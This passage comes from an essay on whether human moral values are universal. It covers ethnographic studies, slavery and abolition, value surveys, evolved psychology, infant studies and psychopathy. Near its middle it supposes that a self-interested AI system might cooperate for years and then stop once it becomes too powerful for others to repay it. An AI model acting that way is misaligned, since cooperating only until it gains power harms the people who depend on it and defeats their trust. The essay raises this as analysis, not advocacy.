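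Milovan Djilas, who grew up in a feuding Montenegrin clan, described the duty of vengeance in *Land Without Justice* (1958) as a debt that clansmen owed their kin for their love and sacrifices. So a man could kill his enemy's innocent cousin out of loyalty and gratitude, two motives that no society in the 60-society study condemned.

The Ilongot of the northern Philippines cut off people's heads into the 1970s. In *Culture and Truth* (1989), the anthropologist Renato Rosaldo writes that older men told him they did it out of grief. A relative's death filled them with rage, and throwing away a victim's head let them throw away the anger too. Rosaldo asked whether they were taking one death in return for another, but they didn't think of it that way. The victim didn't need to have done anything wrong. Young men also wanted to take a head before they married, partly for the right to wear a special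 earring.

The Ilongot were in turn appalled by modern armies. When Rosaldo told them he might have to fight in Vietnam, they offered to hide him. They had seen soldiers in the Second World War, and asked how a man could order his brothers into the line of fire.

Slavery was far more widespread than headhunting. *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), by the sociologist Orlando Patterson, draws on 66 slaveholding societies from the standard sample of 186. Defenders of slavery justified it in very different ways. Aristotle held that some people are slaves by nature and benefit from having a master. The Roman jurist Florentinus admitted that slavery was contrary to nature, but called it a custom common to all peoples. He derived the Latin word for slaves from the practice of sparing captives instead of killing them. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, vice-president of the Confederacy, told a crowd in Georgia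 that the Confederacy's new government rested on the "great truth" that Black people were not the equals of white people.

Slaves left far fewer accounts of what they thought than free people did, though many ran away and some rebelled. When we say a society approved of slavery, we usually mean its free members did, so some of the apparent disagreement between past and present already existed within the past society.

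### Is there a universal rule with real content?

Prinz used practices like these to argue that there are no substantive moral universals, meaning shared rules specific enough to tell people what to do. In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007) and related essays, he considered the most obvious candidate, a rule against harming people. Romans watched gladiators kill one another as entertainment. Many other peoples have tortured enemies, beaten wives and children, or put boys through agonising initiations, and infanticide has been almost as widespread.

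One can defend a universal rule against harm by adding conditions, for example that nobody may harm an innocent member of the group without good reason. But each society then decides who is innocent, who belongs to the group and what counts as a good reason. Prinz could therefore accept most of what Curry and colleagues found, because they recorded agreement about broad concerns. The qualified rule still has some content, because a society that let neighbours kill one another whenever they liked would violate it. There is no good record of such a society.

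Defenders of universals reply that most of these disagreements come from differences in factual beliefs and in whom moral rules cover. Aztec priests believed that the gods had given their own blood to create the world and that the sun needed human blood to keep moving. Someone who believed this and valued human life as much as we do might well sacrifice a few captives to save everyone else.

Slavery is a harder test of this reply. Aristotle and Stephens did base their main argument for slavery on false beliefs about the people they wanted to keep enslaved. But the Romans kept slaves without such beliefs. Florentinus thought slavery unnatural and accepted it anyway. Many Roman slaves were Greeks who worked as doctors and tutors, and a slave formally freed by a citizen usually became a citizen too, which would have been odd if Romans had thought slaves incapable of freedom. Even in the American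 South, slaveholders had a strong financial motive to believe in racial inferiority, so the belief may have been as much a result of slavery as a cause.

The Roman case is better explained by scope, a difference in whom the rules protect. Roman law protected the bodies and freedom of citizens but gave slaves very little protection. Describing the disagreement this way doesn't make it smaller, because a modern reader and Florentinus could agree on every fact about a captive, and on the value of freedom, and still disagree about whether a general may sell him.

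In *Natural Moralities* (2006), Wong takes a position between Prinz's and the universalists'. He argues that there are many true moralities, but that human nature and the purposes of morality rule out many others. A morality has to help people cooperate and help individuals live worthwhile lives. People care about themselves as well as others, so every adequate morality must include some norm of reciprocity, or those who helped others would be exploited by those who didn't. Within these limits, one community may put relationships and shared life first while another puts individual rights first, and Wong thinks neither has to be mistaken. Someone who understands both may feel what he calls moral ambivalence and become less sure that their own ranking is the only right one.

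On Wong's view, cooperation alone would not rule out slavery, since Rome was a stable slave society for centuries. He adds that a morality must be justifiable, without falsehoods, to the people who live under it. This condition rules out the arguments of Aristotle and Stephens, and probably slavery in general, because it is hard to see what true reason a master could give that a slave should accept. A Roman could still have asked why he owed slaves a justification at all. Wong's condition may be a good one, but it already assumes an answer to the question of scope.

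### Was abolition an accident?

In 1750 slavery was legal in most of the world. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law ending slavery in most of its colonies. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, Brazil in 1888, Saudi Arabia in 1962 and Mauritania, the last country to do so, in 1981. The practice has not disappeared, and the International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021. But hardly anyone now defends slavery in public, which makes the shift from accepting it to condemning it one of the largest moral changes on record.

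In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that slavery might easily not have been abolished. It had existed for thousands of years, and organised campaigns to end it everywhere were almost unknown before the eighteenth century. The British campaign grew largely out of the efforts of a few Quakers. At a Quaker meeting in 1738, one of them, Benjamin Lay, stabbed a hollow book containing a bladder of red juice, splashing the slaveholders nearby.

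MacAskill relies heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who asks in *Moral Capital* (2006) why Britons who had long disliked slavery began to act against it in the 1780s. Brown attributes the change to the American Revolution. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and opposing the slave trade became a way for Britons to show that their nation and empire were virtuous. If the American colonies had stayed in the empire, their slaveholders could have joined the Caribbean planters in resisting abolition in London.

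Abolition looks much less accidental under an older theory, which the historian Eric Williams set out in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that Britain turned against the slave trade as its Caribbean colonies declined and industrial capitalism had less use for them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the trade. If Drescher is right, Britain gave up a profitable business, and self-interest does not explain the ban.

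Abolition may also have had a broader cause than economics or a few lucky campaigners, as the number of attempts to end slavery or the slave trade within two decades suggests. Vermont prohibited adult slavery in 1777, and enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose up in 1791 and eventually founded Haiti. Denmark passed a law against its slave trade in 1792, and France abolished colonial slavery in 1794. But Galton's problem applies here too, since the reformers read one another's pamphlets and reacted to the same revolutions. Success wasn't assured either, as Napoleon restored slavery in French colonies in 1802.

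We have only one history to study, so this dispute may never be settled. Brown makes a good case that the timing and form of British abolition were contingent. It is a much bigger step to conclude that slavery might still be legal and respectable today, though MacAskill thinks this was a real possibility.

### Foragers, farmers and fossil fuels

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris thinks values follow from how people get their energy. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), he recalls meeting an old man in rural Greece in 1982 who was riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him with a heavy sack. One of Morris's companions asked why she wasn't riding, and the man replied that she didn't have a donkey.

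Morris argues that each age gets the values it needs. On this view, foragers tend to dislike inequality of power and wealth, because small mobile bands can't support kings and have little to store. Farming feeds far larger populations but needs a lot of organised labour, so farmers tend to accept the rule of kings over subjects, masters over slaves and husbands over wives. Societies that burn fossil fuels need educated workers and mass markets, and their members reject political and sexual inequality, tolerate some inequality of wealth and disapprove strongly of violence.

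The theory explains why opinion moved back towards equality after thousands of years of hierarchy, which would be puzzling if morals steadily improved or decayed over time. But its categories are very broad. Some foragers of the Pacific north-west coast had nobles and slaves, and classical Athens was a farming society in which male citizens governed as equals. In a reply printed in the same book, the classicist Richard Seaford objected that Morris mistakes the values of ruling classes for those of whole societies. This objection is serious because most of the evidence about farmers was left by people who didn't farm.

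Morris thinks there are limits to the values that energy can produce. He lists a few concerns that he believes evolution gave everyone, including fairness, love, and a sense that some things are sacred. Both the Greek villager and the people who questioned him may have thought that spouses should treat each other fairly, but they had very different ideas of what that required.

### Forty years of surveys

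Researchers have tracked changes in values through repeated surveys since 1981. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analyzed World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. They measured how far apart the countries' averages were on 40 values in each survey round, and found that the gaps had widened on 27.

The spread of opinion grew most on questions of personal freedom and obedience. It rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

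The early surveys covered few countries, so the 141% may partly reflect which countries joined later. But Jackson and Medvedev also followed the same 33 countries through three decades. These countries' values moved apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, then showed no significant further change in the 2010s. Values in neighbouring countries became more alike, even as values worldwide diverged.

Rich Western countries account for much of the divergence. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (2026) suggests that modernisation helps each culture's existing values to develop. Higher education may counter this divergence. According to LSE, a 2026 study by White and Muthukrishna found that more educated people around the world tend to be culturally closer to Western countries.

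Countries' values can grow further apart even when they change in the same direction. Between 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap between them widened from 0.20 to 0.30.

In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) found that such common directions are typical. They estimated how opinion had changed on 33 moral issues in up to 94 societies. When they randomly split the societies into two groups, the issues that moved most in one group tended to move most in the other, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. The table below gives some of their estimates from societies with complete data (50 for the first five opinions, 14 for the last two). Each figure is the number by which the ratio of people who agree to people who disagree was multiplied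 each decade, so a figure above 1 means that agreement grew.

| Opinion | Change in the ratio per decade |
|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable | × 1.93 |
| Divorce is justifiable | × 1.48 |
| Abortion is justifiable | × 1.32 |
| Parents should do their best for their children even at their own expense | × 1.20 |
| One must always love and respect one's parents | × 0.92 |
| Immigrants should have the same rights | × 0.85 |
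| Men and women should follow traditional roles | × 0.71 |

If the odds of accepting homosexuality grow by a factor of 1.93 per decade, they grow about 14-fold over four decades, which would raise acceptance in a country from 10% to 61%. Views about parents and children changed much more slowly, and people became somewhat more likely to say that parents should make sacrifices.

Strimling and colleagues explain these trends by the arguments available to each side. Nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm, fairness and freedom, they say, while only some people respond to appeals to authority, loyalty or purity. Opinions that people can defend with the first kind of argument should therefore gradually spread. Participants in the United States and Greece rated which arguments supported each opinion, and these ratings correlated with the worldwide changes at 0.63. However, the participants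 rated the arguments after most of the changes had happened, and may have found it easier to think of good arguments for the winning side.

The theory's prediction was wrong for immigrants' rights. Giving immigrants the same rights as citizens seems fairer, but support for it fell even as people became more tolerant of how others live. The decline could be due to chance in the 14 societies with complete data, but it was clearer in a larger set of 25.

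Smaller rules about everyday behaviour have loosened too. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) compared ratings from the early 2000s with new ones from more than 20 societies and found that people now consider more behaviour appropriate.

Genetic change can explain hardly any of this. Forty years is less than two human generations, and many people changed their minds within their own lifetimes. Slavery went from legal in most of the world to illegal everywhere in under 250 years, or about nine generations. Farming began more than 10,000 years ago, long enough for some populations to evolve the ability to digest milk as adults, so small genetic changes in psychology are possible over that period. But Morris's fossil-fuel values spread within about two centuries, among people whose brains were almost certainly much the same as those of their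 farming great-grandparents.

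## Why do the same values recur?

Shared genes might explain why some values have hardly changed, though genetic change can't explain why others have changed so much in the last few centuries. Premise 2 of the argument about the future depends on this explanation, because it attributes the limits on human values to evolved architecture. Curry and colleagues leave the matter open by allowing for both instincts and customs, and Bloom complained that they make no specific claims about which parts are innate, learned or chosen.

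A value could recur because natural selection gave everyone psychological mechanisms that lead people to hold it. Separate societies could also have learned the same lesson. For example, people in the Middle East, China, Mexico and New Guinea took up farming without copying one another, and nobody attributes farming to an instinct. Societies may also have inherited or borrowed a value from a common culture, as much of the world did with the seven-day week. Some of the agreement may be an artefact, because ethnographers describe unfamiliar customs in familiar moral words and coders then count those words.

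More than one of these explanations can be true of the same value. But they lead to very different expectations about what beings would value if they lived in new conditions or had no human ancestors.

### Borrowed values and misread ones

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs among more than 300 peoples to the Anthropological Institute in London. He argued that certain customs tended to occur together because they were causally connected. The institute's president, the statistician Francis Galton, asked how many of these peoples had arrived at their customs independently. If several had copied a single source, Tylor was counting one event several times. Anthropologists call this difficulty Galton's problem.

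A standard formula shows how much it can matter. If n societies fall into clusters of m related societies, and r is the correlation between members of the same cluster, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent societies. Curry and colleagues found that people approved of respect for property in 54 societies, and in none of these did people generally condemn it. If the 54 were a random and independent sample, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 5.4% of all societies condemn it, since 0.946⁵⁴ ≈ 0.05. If they came in clusters of about five with a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth only 18 independent societies, and the limit would rise to about 15%. For fairness, which had evidence from only nine societies, the limit is 28% even if all nine are independent.

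Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing societies that are far apart or speak unrelated languages. Curry and colleagues accept that their sample of 60 doesn't solve it completely, and recommend two statistical techniques that would let researchers use about 200 societies. Two-stage instrumental variables regression treats the customs of a society's neighbours as one possible cause of its own:

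y = λWy + Xβ + ε

Here y is how strongly each society holds the value, Wy is the average among its neighbours or linguistic relatives, X describes local conditions such as warfare or trade, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient λ measures how closely societies resemble their neighbours after accounting for local conditions. Because neighbours influence each other, researchers replace the neighbours' actual values with predictions based on the neighbours' own conditions. The other technique, multiple imputation, fills each gap in the records with several plausible values, so researchers don't have to discard societies with missing information.

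Some anthropologists use family trees of languages instead. If ten societies with related languages share a rule, and their common ancestors probably had it too, the anthropologists count the rule as having arisen once.

If every society holds a value, a regression has no differences to explain and a family tree of societies has no changes to count. Galton's problem, the difficulty of telling independent origins from shared ancestry or borrowing, is therefore hardest to solve for true universals.

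Curry and colleagues found no significant difference between six world regions in how often the seven values appeared, which is weak evidence against their recent spread from a single civilisation. The study had only about ten societies in each region, so it could have detected only large differences. The values could also have spread much earlier, as moral traditions carried by the people from Africa who began to settle the rest of the world roughly 60,000 years ago.

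Such a tradition would have had to survive about 2,000 generations. If each people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing it in each generation, only about 14% would still have it today (0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14). Traditions do disappear, as lullabies seem to have done among the Northern Aché. So if a value has lasted everywhere, that is probably because it was useful or because people are naturally drawn to it.

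The way the evidence was recorded probably explains some of the agreement too, since under the coding rules a "mere mention" of property rights counted as approval. But the agreement doesn't depend entirely on ethnographers' accounts, because Schwartz's respondents rated their own values and the kitchen videos show people passing the knife.

### One design with many settings

*On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) makes the best-known argument that inherited psychology must be nearly the same in everyone. It tries to explain how people can share a common nature even though each has a unique combination of genes.

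One explanation starts from complex adaptations, such as the womb or the visual system. These are systems of interdependent parts that natural selection has shaped for some function. Specifying such a system takes hundreds or thousands of genes whose effects have to fit together. As in a car engine, a radical change to one part will usually stop the whole system from working unless other parts change to match.

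Sexual reproduction makes it hard to keep genes that work together in one set, because each parent passes on a random half of their genes. Suppose a mental mechanism had two possible designs, each requiring its own versions of ten genes. In a simplified model, a child whose parents have different designs gets each version from one parent or the other at random. The chance of getting a complete set for either design is then 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 512. Nearly all such children would have a mix of parts from both designs, which might not work together at all.

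Tooby and Cosmides conclude that people of the same age and sex have nearly the same functional design. Even sex differences fit their reasoning, because men carry almost all the genes for building a womb, and a genetic switch on the Y chromosome determines which of two developmental programmes runs. In alligators, the switch is the temperature at which the eggs incubate.

People differ mostly in degree. Stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity, but everyone has one. Everyone may also have the same mechanism for aggression, though some people are easier to provoke. Tooby and Cosmides think much of this variation is a side effect of the struggle against parasites. A parasite that has adapted to one person's proteins can easily attack anyone else who has the same ones, so having different proteins helps protect people. They compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, one built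 of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Residents would find the same rooms in the same places, but termites from the wooden house couldn't eat the other two.

Most genetic variation also lies within groups. Tooby and Cosmides cite figures that put 85% of it between members of the same local population, 8% between tribes or nations of the same "race", and 7% between "races". If inherited psychology varies in the same way, genes are unlikely to explain most of the moral differences between societies.

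A uniform design can still produce different values. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that the same mechanism might make people aggressive where others victimise the passive, and peaceful where others punish aggression. They also point out that a female ant can become a worker or a queen depending on what she eats, but no diet will turn her into a dog. If evolved architecture limits human values, it presumably does so by allowing only a limited range of outcomes, and the values of past societies may not cover that whole range.

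### The psychological unity of humankind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, took up this argument in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), the source of the calculation about six genes, each carried by a tenth of the population. Yudkowsky adds that a universal design is hard to change. Once several genes depend on another gene, a change to that gene is likely to disrupt them, so it tends to stay as it is. Some human genes that control embryonic development still have recognisable counterparts in fruit flies.

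He infers that even Einstein's brain had almost the same design as a very unintelligent person's. The only exception he allows to psychological unity is that selection has favoured different emotions in men and women. As evidence for this unity, he cites the claim that people in every known culture express joy, fear and anger with the same facial expressions. That claim now looks less secure, because in 2016 Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported that adolescents in the Trobriand Islands consistently matched anger and threat to the gasping face that Westerners read as fear.

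Some of the essay's first readers objected that different psychological types can coexist if each does better when it is rare, a process called frequency-dependent selection. In the example of the fishing spot worth 4, where losing a fight is worth −10, people who always fight and people who always give way do equally well when 40% of the population are fighters. If there were more fighters, they would meet each other too often and do worse than those who give way. In general, the stable share of fighters is the value of the prize divided by the size of the loss from losing a fight, as long as the loss is larger than the prize.

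Tooby and Cosmides had already accepted that such mixtures can exist. They argued that everyone must carry the genes for both strategies, and that either an environmental cue or a single gene selects between them. They expect environmental cues to be more common, because people who can assess their situation will usually do better than people whose strategy is fixed at conception. The members of a population could therefore all have the same underlying machinery and still hold very different values.

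Traits that depend on many genes of small effect raise a different difficulty. Loïc Yengo and colleagues (2022) linked about 12,000 genetic variants to height. Almost any combination of them produces a working body, so reshuffling them does no harm, and heights vary widely. Concern for strangers or respect for authority might vary similarly. If so, two people could share a design and still rank loyalty, fairness and obedience quite differently. Tooby and Cosmides accept such variation, but their argument doesn't limit how much it could matter to values.

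Selection has also continued since people spread around the world. Tooby and Cosmides mention milk digestion and resistance to malaria as examples, and doubt that the best threshold for anger has been exactly the same everywhere. Ali Akbari and colleagues (2024) used ancient DNA to identify about 350 places in the genome where selection seems to have acted in western Eurasia during the past 14,000 years. Such changes could adjust the typical strength of a drive fairly quickly, but a complex new drive would take far longer to evolve.

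The argument from sexual reproduction gives good reason to expect a common design, but it doesn't establish whether that design contains anything specifically moral.

### How much of morality is innate?

Tooby and Cosmides point out that every theory of learning assumes some innate machinery, because something must determine what a child picks up from its surroundings. Moral nativists make the stronger claim that some of this machinery evolved for morality.

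The philosopher and legal scholar John Mikhail compares moral judgement to grammar in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011). His main evidence comes from stories about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Many people think it acceptable to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, but not to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) put such cases to 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, more people accepted diverting the trolley than pushing the man. On average across countries, 81% accepted diverting it and 51% accepted pushing him.

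Mikhail argues that people unconsciously analyse an act into its goal, means and side effects, then apply rules against killing and battery. In the trolley problem, pushing a man off a footbridge uses battery as a means to save five people, whereas diverting the trolley onto another track kills one person as a side effect. People make such distinctions without being able to explain them, as they do with grammar. Because adults rarely teach children these principles, Mikhail concludes that at least some of them are innate.

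Shaun Nichols and colleagues (2016) answered that children could infer some of these distinctions from very little evidence. Adults often tell children not to hit or steal, but seldom blame them for failing to stop someone else from doing so. A child who hears only about forbidden actions can reasonably conclude that the rules concern what people do and not everything they allow to happen. This doesn't explain every trolley judgement, but it weakens the argument that children could not have learned the principles.

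Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich propose an innate system with much less moral content. In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2006), they describe one mechanism that lets people learn the local rules from what others do and punish, and another that motivates them to follow these rules for their own sake and to punish those who break them. Their society supplies most of the content. On this theory, the same psychology could support slavery in Rome and the campaign against it in Britain.

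Sripada suggests that some rules recur because inherited biases make them easier to learn or more attractive. Even a weak bias could have a large effect over time. If the odds that a society has a rule grow by 5% each generation, the rule will spread from 9% of societies to 93% in 100 generations. Nichols found a possible example of such a bias in an etiquette manual that Erasmus wrote in 1530. The manual's rules against disgusting behaviour were more likely than its other rules to survive into modern manners.

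Prinz denies that morality is innate. In his account, children come to feel bad about breaking rules because adults punish them, withdraw affection or draw attention to someone's distress. The emotions involved are innate, but they didn't evolve for morality. Nearly every society restricts violence and theft among its members, Prinz thinks, because a society without such rules would have trouble surviving. This is close to Locke's explanation.

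Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon find it plausible that people evolved to learn and enforce norms, but they see no good evidence that people evolved to have specifically *moral* norms. By moral norms they mean a distinct class of norms that people take to be more serious than custom and independent of anyone's authority. Machery and Mallon wrote in 2010, "We do not know whether moral norms are present in every culture" (quoted by Curry and colleagues). Machery later argued that the distinction between moral norms and other norms is a historical invention. If he is right, an ethnographer who calls a local rule "moral" may be applying a category that the people there lack.

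A value could still be universal in this case, since people everywhere might condemn theft even if some thought of it the way they think of bad manners. But the disagreement affects the argument about the future. If Mikhail is right, some rules are part of human nature and should be hard to remove. Sripada and Stich's view implies instead that our descendants could sincerely adopt almost any rule their society taught and enforced, though some rules would spread more easily than others.

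### Helpers and hinderers

Infants have had little time to learn, so their preferences may help separate innate values from acquired ones. In 2007 the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that seemed to be trying to climb a hill. A second shape pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. When the experimenters then offered the infants these last two shapes, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

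Some later researchers could not reproduce this result. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone followed detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. ManyBabies, a network of infant research laboratories, ran a much larger test, reported in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025). The network tested 1,018 infants at 37 laboratories on five continents and could use the results of 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Among those who saw the climber, 49.3% chose the helper. Other infants saw the shapes push an inanimate object, and 55.9% of them chose the shape that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from 50%.

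This is strong evidence that the hill scene doesn't reliably produce a preference for helpers at that age. But researchers have tried many other scenes. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, an analysis done after the ManyBabies result, combines 181 estimates from 4,036 infants. On average, 64% preferred characters who helped, comforted others or acted fairly, with a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 68%. The average would be 64% if 28% of infants always chose the helpful character and the rest chose at random (0.28 + 0.72/2 = 0.64). The analysis found no sign that unfavourable studies had gone unpublished, but studies with more infants tended to find smaller effects, so the true figure may be lower.

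Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed infants a puppet show over video calls. A bear repeatedly dropped its ball, and one rabbit gave it back while another ran off with it. When both rabbits then appeared on the screen, 22 of 24 infants looked longer at the helper, for an average of 10.1 seconds compared with 6.6 for the other rabbit.

However, this preference was fragile. In the next experiment, one of the rabbits acted out of character on the last of its five turns, and only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit. Only one of the planned analyses still showed a preference. When the uncharacteristic act came first, Woo and colleagues found no preference.

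The earliest evidence comes from newborns. Geraci, Surian and colleagues showed five-day-old babies pairs of videos (*Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, 2025). The babies looked longer at a character approaching another than at one avoiding it in one experiment, and longer at helping than at hindering in two more. They showed no such preference when the researchers removed the social interaction. Hamlin, who worked on the study, argues in UBC's *Kindness counts* that babies this young are very unlikely to have learned the preference entirely from experience, because they sleep most of the time and see poorly at a distance.

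But a baby can look longer at something without approving of it. Even when older infants respond to helping, they may not be judging the helper's character. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (Pepe, Woo and colleagues, 2026) found that infants took helping as evidence of a relationship between two individuals, not as a sign that the helper was generally kind. Knowing who cares about whom would be useful to a baby whether or not it had any moral views.

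The preference seems to be neither unique to humans nor common to all social animals. *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer* (2025) reports no preference among these monkeys in the hill task. It also reviews experiments in which chimpanzees, orangutans and horses preferred generous people to selfish ones, while cats did not. Some animals may have evolved a tendency to seek out useful partners, or they may have learned it from living with people.

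Infants probably have an early preference for helpful individuals, though it is weaker and less reliable than the first experiments suggested. This preference would be a good starting point for learning to value cooperation. It is not evidence that respect for property or deference to superiors is innate, even though these values appear in many of the 60 societies.

### If the problem goes away

The four explanations make different predictions about what would happen in new circumstances.

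| Why the value recurs | If human circumstances change | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited psychology | The tendency lasts as long as the genes do, but may show itself differently | Absent, unless training reproduces it |
| Societies solving the same problem | The value may fade once the problem has gone | Likely in systems that face the same problem |
| Common culture | The value lasts as long as people pass it on | Likely in systems that learn from that culture |
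| Artefact of recording | Better records show more variation than researchers had thought | No reason to expect it |

An inherited tendency can persist long after it stops being useful. A taste for sugar presumably helped our ancestors when sweet food was scarce, and people still have it in cities where sugar harms their health. Likewise, if gratitude is an adaptation, our descendants might go on feeling it even if they gained nothing from returning favours.

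Values that people adopt only because they solve a problem are less secure. Suppose that whenever two individuals meet, each can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, and that after each meeting there is a probability w that they will meet again. If both always help, each can expect a total of (b − c)/(1 − w). If one cheats and the other never helps again, the cheat gets b once and nothing more. Helping is therefore the better policy only if

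w > c/b

If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 3, it benefits the helper on average as long as the chance of another meeting is more than a third. None of this depends on genes or human emotions. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs played a similar game against each other. Tit for Tat, a very simple program that cooperated on the first move and then copied its partner's last move, won both.

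AI systems that deal with each other repeatedly might therefore arrive at reciprocity on their own. Experiments with language models can't easily show this, because the models may have learned the solution from human writing. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues reported that groups of language-model agents developed shared names for things without central direction. But the models were presumably trained on many descriptions of how people reach agreement, so culture learned from humans could explain the result as well as the agents' shared need to coordinate does.

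The formula also shows when a purely self-interested agent would stop cooperating. If it became so powerful that others could do almost nothing for it, the benefit it could expect in return would fall below the cost of helping. Then c/b would be greater than 1, and cooperating wouldn't be worthwhile even if they were certain to meet again. Bloom argues that rats and dogs cooperate but presumably have no notion of right and wrong, so the need to cooperate can't be enough to explain why people see it as a duty. An AI system might likewise cooperate reliably for years without valuing cooperation for its own sake.

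People who gain that much power may still feel gratitude or pity towards those who can do nothing for them. But Roman slaveholders had much the same evolved psychology as we do, and most of them kept their slaves.

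## What happens to values when brains or genes differ?

If evolved architecture limits human values, a different architecture should allow different ones. Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once it was about as intelligent as a human. He reasoned that hunger soon passes but the social instincts are always present, so an animal that could remember eating while its companions starved would later wish it had shared.

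However, that conscience need not resemble ours. Darwin wrote that if people grew up "under precisely the same conditions as hive-bees", unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin doubted it, since some human societies had controlled their populations by killing baby girls.

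Darwin doesn't make clear whether these imagined people have human instincts or those of bees. If only their upbringing is different, the example is about plasticity. But his explanation depends on bee instincts that evolved because they benefited the hive. To help separate the effects of upbringing and instinct, researchers can study people whose brains or genes differ from those of others in the same society.

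### Knowing the rules without caring

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose main features include a lack of empathy and guilt, manipulativeness and poor self-control. The standard diagnostic instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, scores people from 0 to 40 using an interview and their records, with a usual threshold of 30. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults and estimated the prevalence at 4.5% across all instruments but only 1.2% with the checklist. Psychopathy seems to be a matter of degree, so the number of people counted as psychopaths depends on the threshold.

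Early studies suggested that psychopaths don't understand how moral rules differ from conventions, because they tended to treat hitting a waiter and wearing pyjamas to a restaurant as equally forbidden. But Aharoni and colleagues, in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), gave 109 prisoners a version of this test that was harder to answer strategically. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they told the two kinds of wrong apart.

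Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. All three groups were less willing to harm someone with their own hands than by impersonal means such as flipping a switch, and answers did not differ significantly between the groups. With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. On four of the 11 dilemmas about harming one person to help others, the psychopaths were 20 to 40 percentage points more willing to cause the harm.

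A larger body of evidence also points to a small difference. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of 4,376 people and found a correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation. The true correlation may be even lower, because the average was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones.

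In a smaller set of studies, Marshall and colleagues looked at how much weight people gave to each of the five moral foundations. Although psychopathy is closely associated with cruelty, people with more psychopathic traits gave only modestly less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and fairness (−0.17). The correlation for loyalty was −0.07 and could have been due to chance.

Some experiments suggest that psychopathic traits affect some moral judgments and choices more than others. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that people with many psychopathic traits judged it less wrong to frighten someone, but hardly differed from others in their judgments about physical injury. The paper proposes that people can condemn an injury by recalling a rule, but need to respond to a victim's distress to see why frightening someone is wrong. *High levels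 of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found that people with many such traits differed from others in what they said they would do, but not in what they called acceptable. This result is uncertain because Cima and colleagues had also asked people what they would do and found no difference.

On balance, psychopaths seem to know which acts their society condemns and to mostly agree with those judgements when asked. But they lack much of the concern for victims that would lead them to put these judgements ahead of money, sex or amusement. They may also make themselves sound more moral than they are, since dishonesty is one of the symptoms of psychopathy.

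### Brain damage early and late

A brain injury in adulthood can show what happens when the brain changes after someone has learned their society's values. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient known as EVR, who had led a successful life until surgeons removed a tumour when he was 35. The operation damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps people use their feelings to make decisions. EVR still scored very well on intelligence tests and could reason about moral dilemmas, but he went bankrupt, divorced twice and could spend hours deciding where to have dinner.

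Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six people who had suffered such damage as adults. One dilemma asked whether they would smother a crying baby to stop enemy soldiers from finding and killing a whole group, including the baby. The patients were more willing than other people to cause direct harm when it would save more lives. They answered normally when the harm was impersonal, and they rejected harming others for selfish reasons. In 2010, Liane Young and colleagues found that nine such patients were also unusually lenient towards people who tried to kill someone and failed. These patients still thought that lives mattered, but they gave less weight to a wrongdoer's intentions and to their own aversion to direct harm.

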